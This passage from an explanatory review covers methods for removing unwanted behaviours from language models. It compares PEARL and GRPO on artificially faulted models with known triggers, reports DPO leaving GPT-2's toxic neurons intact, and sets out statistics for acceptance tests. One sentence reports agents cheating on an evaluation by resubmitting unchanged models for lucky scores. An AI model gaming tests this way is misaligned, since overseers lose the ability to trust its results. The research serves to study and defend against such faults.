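The misbehaviour rate was 29.5 per cent before removal. PEARL left the model more resistant to insecure code than the original model. On 48 new prompts, the PEARL model's misbehaviour rate was 1.6 per cent after removal and 2.0 per cent after 18,000 examples, so the result does not depend on the eight prompts of the main test. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 53.3 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent for the original model, and He and colleagues report larger losses for supervised fine-tuning. Harmless training did not bring back the broad misbehaviour under any method they tested.

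This table overstates PEARL's advantage over GRPO, because PEARL used three times as many rollouts and the preliminary supervised training made GRPO worse here. Without that training, and with 24 rollouts per prompt for both methods, GRPO's rate of misaligned replies rose from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent after 18,000 examples, while PEARL's stayed at about 0.1 per cent. PEARL still did better, but in a sample of 800 the difference was between about 12 misaligned replies and one.

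Artificial test models make such comparisons possible because the experimenter knows the trigger and has the data that caused the fault. They may also make removal look easier than it usually is. A short fine-tuning run added these behaviours, whereas GPT-2's toxicity came from pretraining on web text. Both behaviours were also common and fairly easy to judge. With a subtler fault, the judge's errors could enter PEARL's pool. He et al. also note that one misbehaving model supplies only the kinds of bad opening it happens to produce.

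### Bypassed or erased

A behaviour can return quickly if training leaves the parts of the network that produce it intact. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for these parts in GPT-2 medium. Each of the 4,096 neurons in a feed-forward layer activates when the model's internal representation of the text points in a certain direction. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to that representation, which makes some next words more likely. They found neurons whose vectors promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one such vector from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

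They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' vectors had hardly changed. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the representation so that these neurons activated less often. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues made seven toxic neurons ten times as sensitive. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, while perplexity stayed at about 23.3.

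This experiment shows that the toxic neurons still worked after DPO, but not that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by bypassing them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this explanation by taking several models that had not undergone DPO and giving their toxic neurons the activations they had after DPO, with everything else unchanged. This produced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The original explanation is therefore incomplete, but the finding that the toxic vectors survive DPO still stands.

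Another approach trains directly against the model's internal representation of toxicity. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared removing toxic language with removing dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. A standard method for removing knowledge pushes the model's representation of dangerous text towards a random direction while leaving its representation of ordinary text unchanged. A variant of this objective lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent.

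Atil and colleagues attribute this to how toxicity is spread through the network. Simple classifiers trained to detect it at different layers mostly relied on quite different directions. Their alternative objective penalises the part of the representation along the toxic direction at nine layers at once, and it lowered toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They combined non-toxicity and general knowledge in a score from 0 to 1, which rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models.

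The results support choosing the objective to fit the behaviour, but Atil and colleagues did not test whether the reduction survives further training. Their objective also changes how the model represents toxic text it reads, which could weaken the model's ability to tell a user whether a message is abusive. Their general-knowledge test would probably not detect that loss.

### Does low drift cost durability?

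A model trained to stay close to its base may keep the ability to produce the unwanted behaviour. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL term causes this by discouraging large changes to any weight, but they did not test the idea by training without the term. A KL penalty also acts on output probabilities rather than weights, and two networks with identical outputs can have very different weights.

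Reverse KL can be very low even if training has completely changed how the model continues after a bad opening, because it weights each change by how often the trained model writes the text that comes before it. Suppose the trained model starts a reply badly once in 1,000 times, and learning to recover changes the rest of the reply by 5 nats. This adds only 0.005 nats to the reverse KL. Forward KL weights the change by how often the base model writes the bad opening. If that is a fifth of the time, a change of the same size adds 1 nat, so a penalty on forward KL, as in Quark, would discourage this kind of change much more strongly.

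He and colleagues' experiments do not show that low drift makes the removal less durable either. On the broad version, the effects of GRPO and PEARL lasted longer than those of supervised fine-tuning, although on-policy methods usually drift less. Gradient ascent badly damaged Qwen's answers to hinted questions, and on the broad version its effect on insecure code wore off about as much as that of supervised fine-tuning. Which situations the training covered seems to matter more than how far the model moved. But He and colleagues reported accuracy instead of KL, and their narrow-cue runs used no KL penalty. To settle the question, researchers would need to take models with the same rate of unwanted replies but different amounts of drift and give them all the same further training.

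### An acceptance test with numbers

A developer who wants evidence that a behaviour appears in no more than one reply in 1,000 can sample 3,000 independent replies and check that none shows it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is 0.000998. A sample with no cases therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a service that writes a million replies a day would still produce about 1,000 that show the behaviour.

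The bound holds only for the distribution the prompts were drawn from. Suppose the model always misbehaves on a trigger found in one prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would not contain the trigger 74 per cent of the time, and the model would pass. Prompts with known triggers therefore need their own 3,000 samples. The replies must also be independent, so the test needs one reply to each of 3,000 randomly drawn prompts. Thirty replies to each of 100 prompts would reveal much less about other prompts.

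Scorer errors weaken the bound further. If the scorer catches only 80 per cent of bad replies, the upper bound rises to about 0.125 per cent. People should read any flagged replies, because a few false alarms would otherwise make a good model fail the test.

The number of times a model can take the test has to be fixed in advance. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent passes a single test 5 per cent of the time, but has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten tests with fresh samples. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

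Allowing no bad replies is also strict, since a model with a true rate of 0.02 per cent would fail the test 45 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to tolerate one bad reply can sample about 4,750 prompts, which gives the same 0.1 per cent bound. Any further fine-tuning produces a different model, so the developer has to repeat the test on new prompts.
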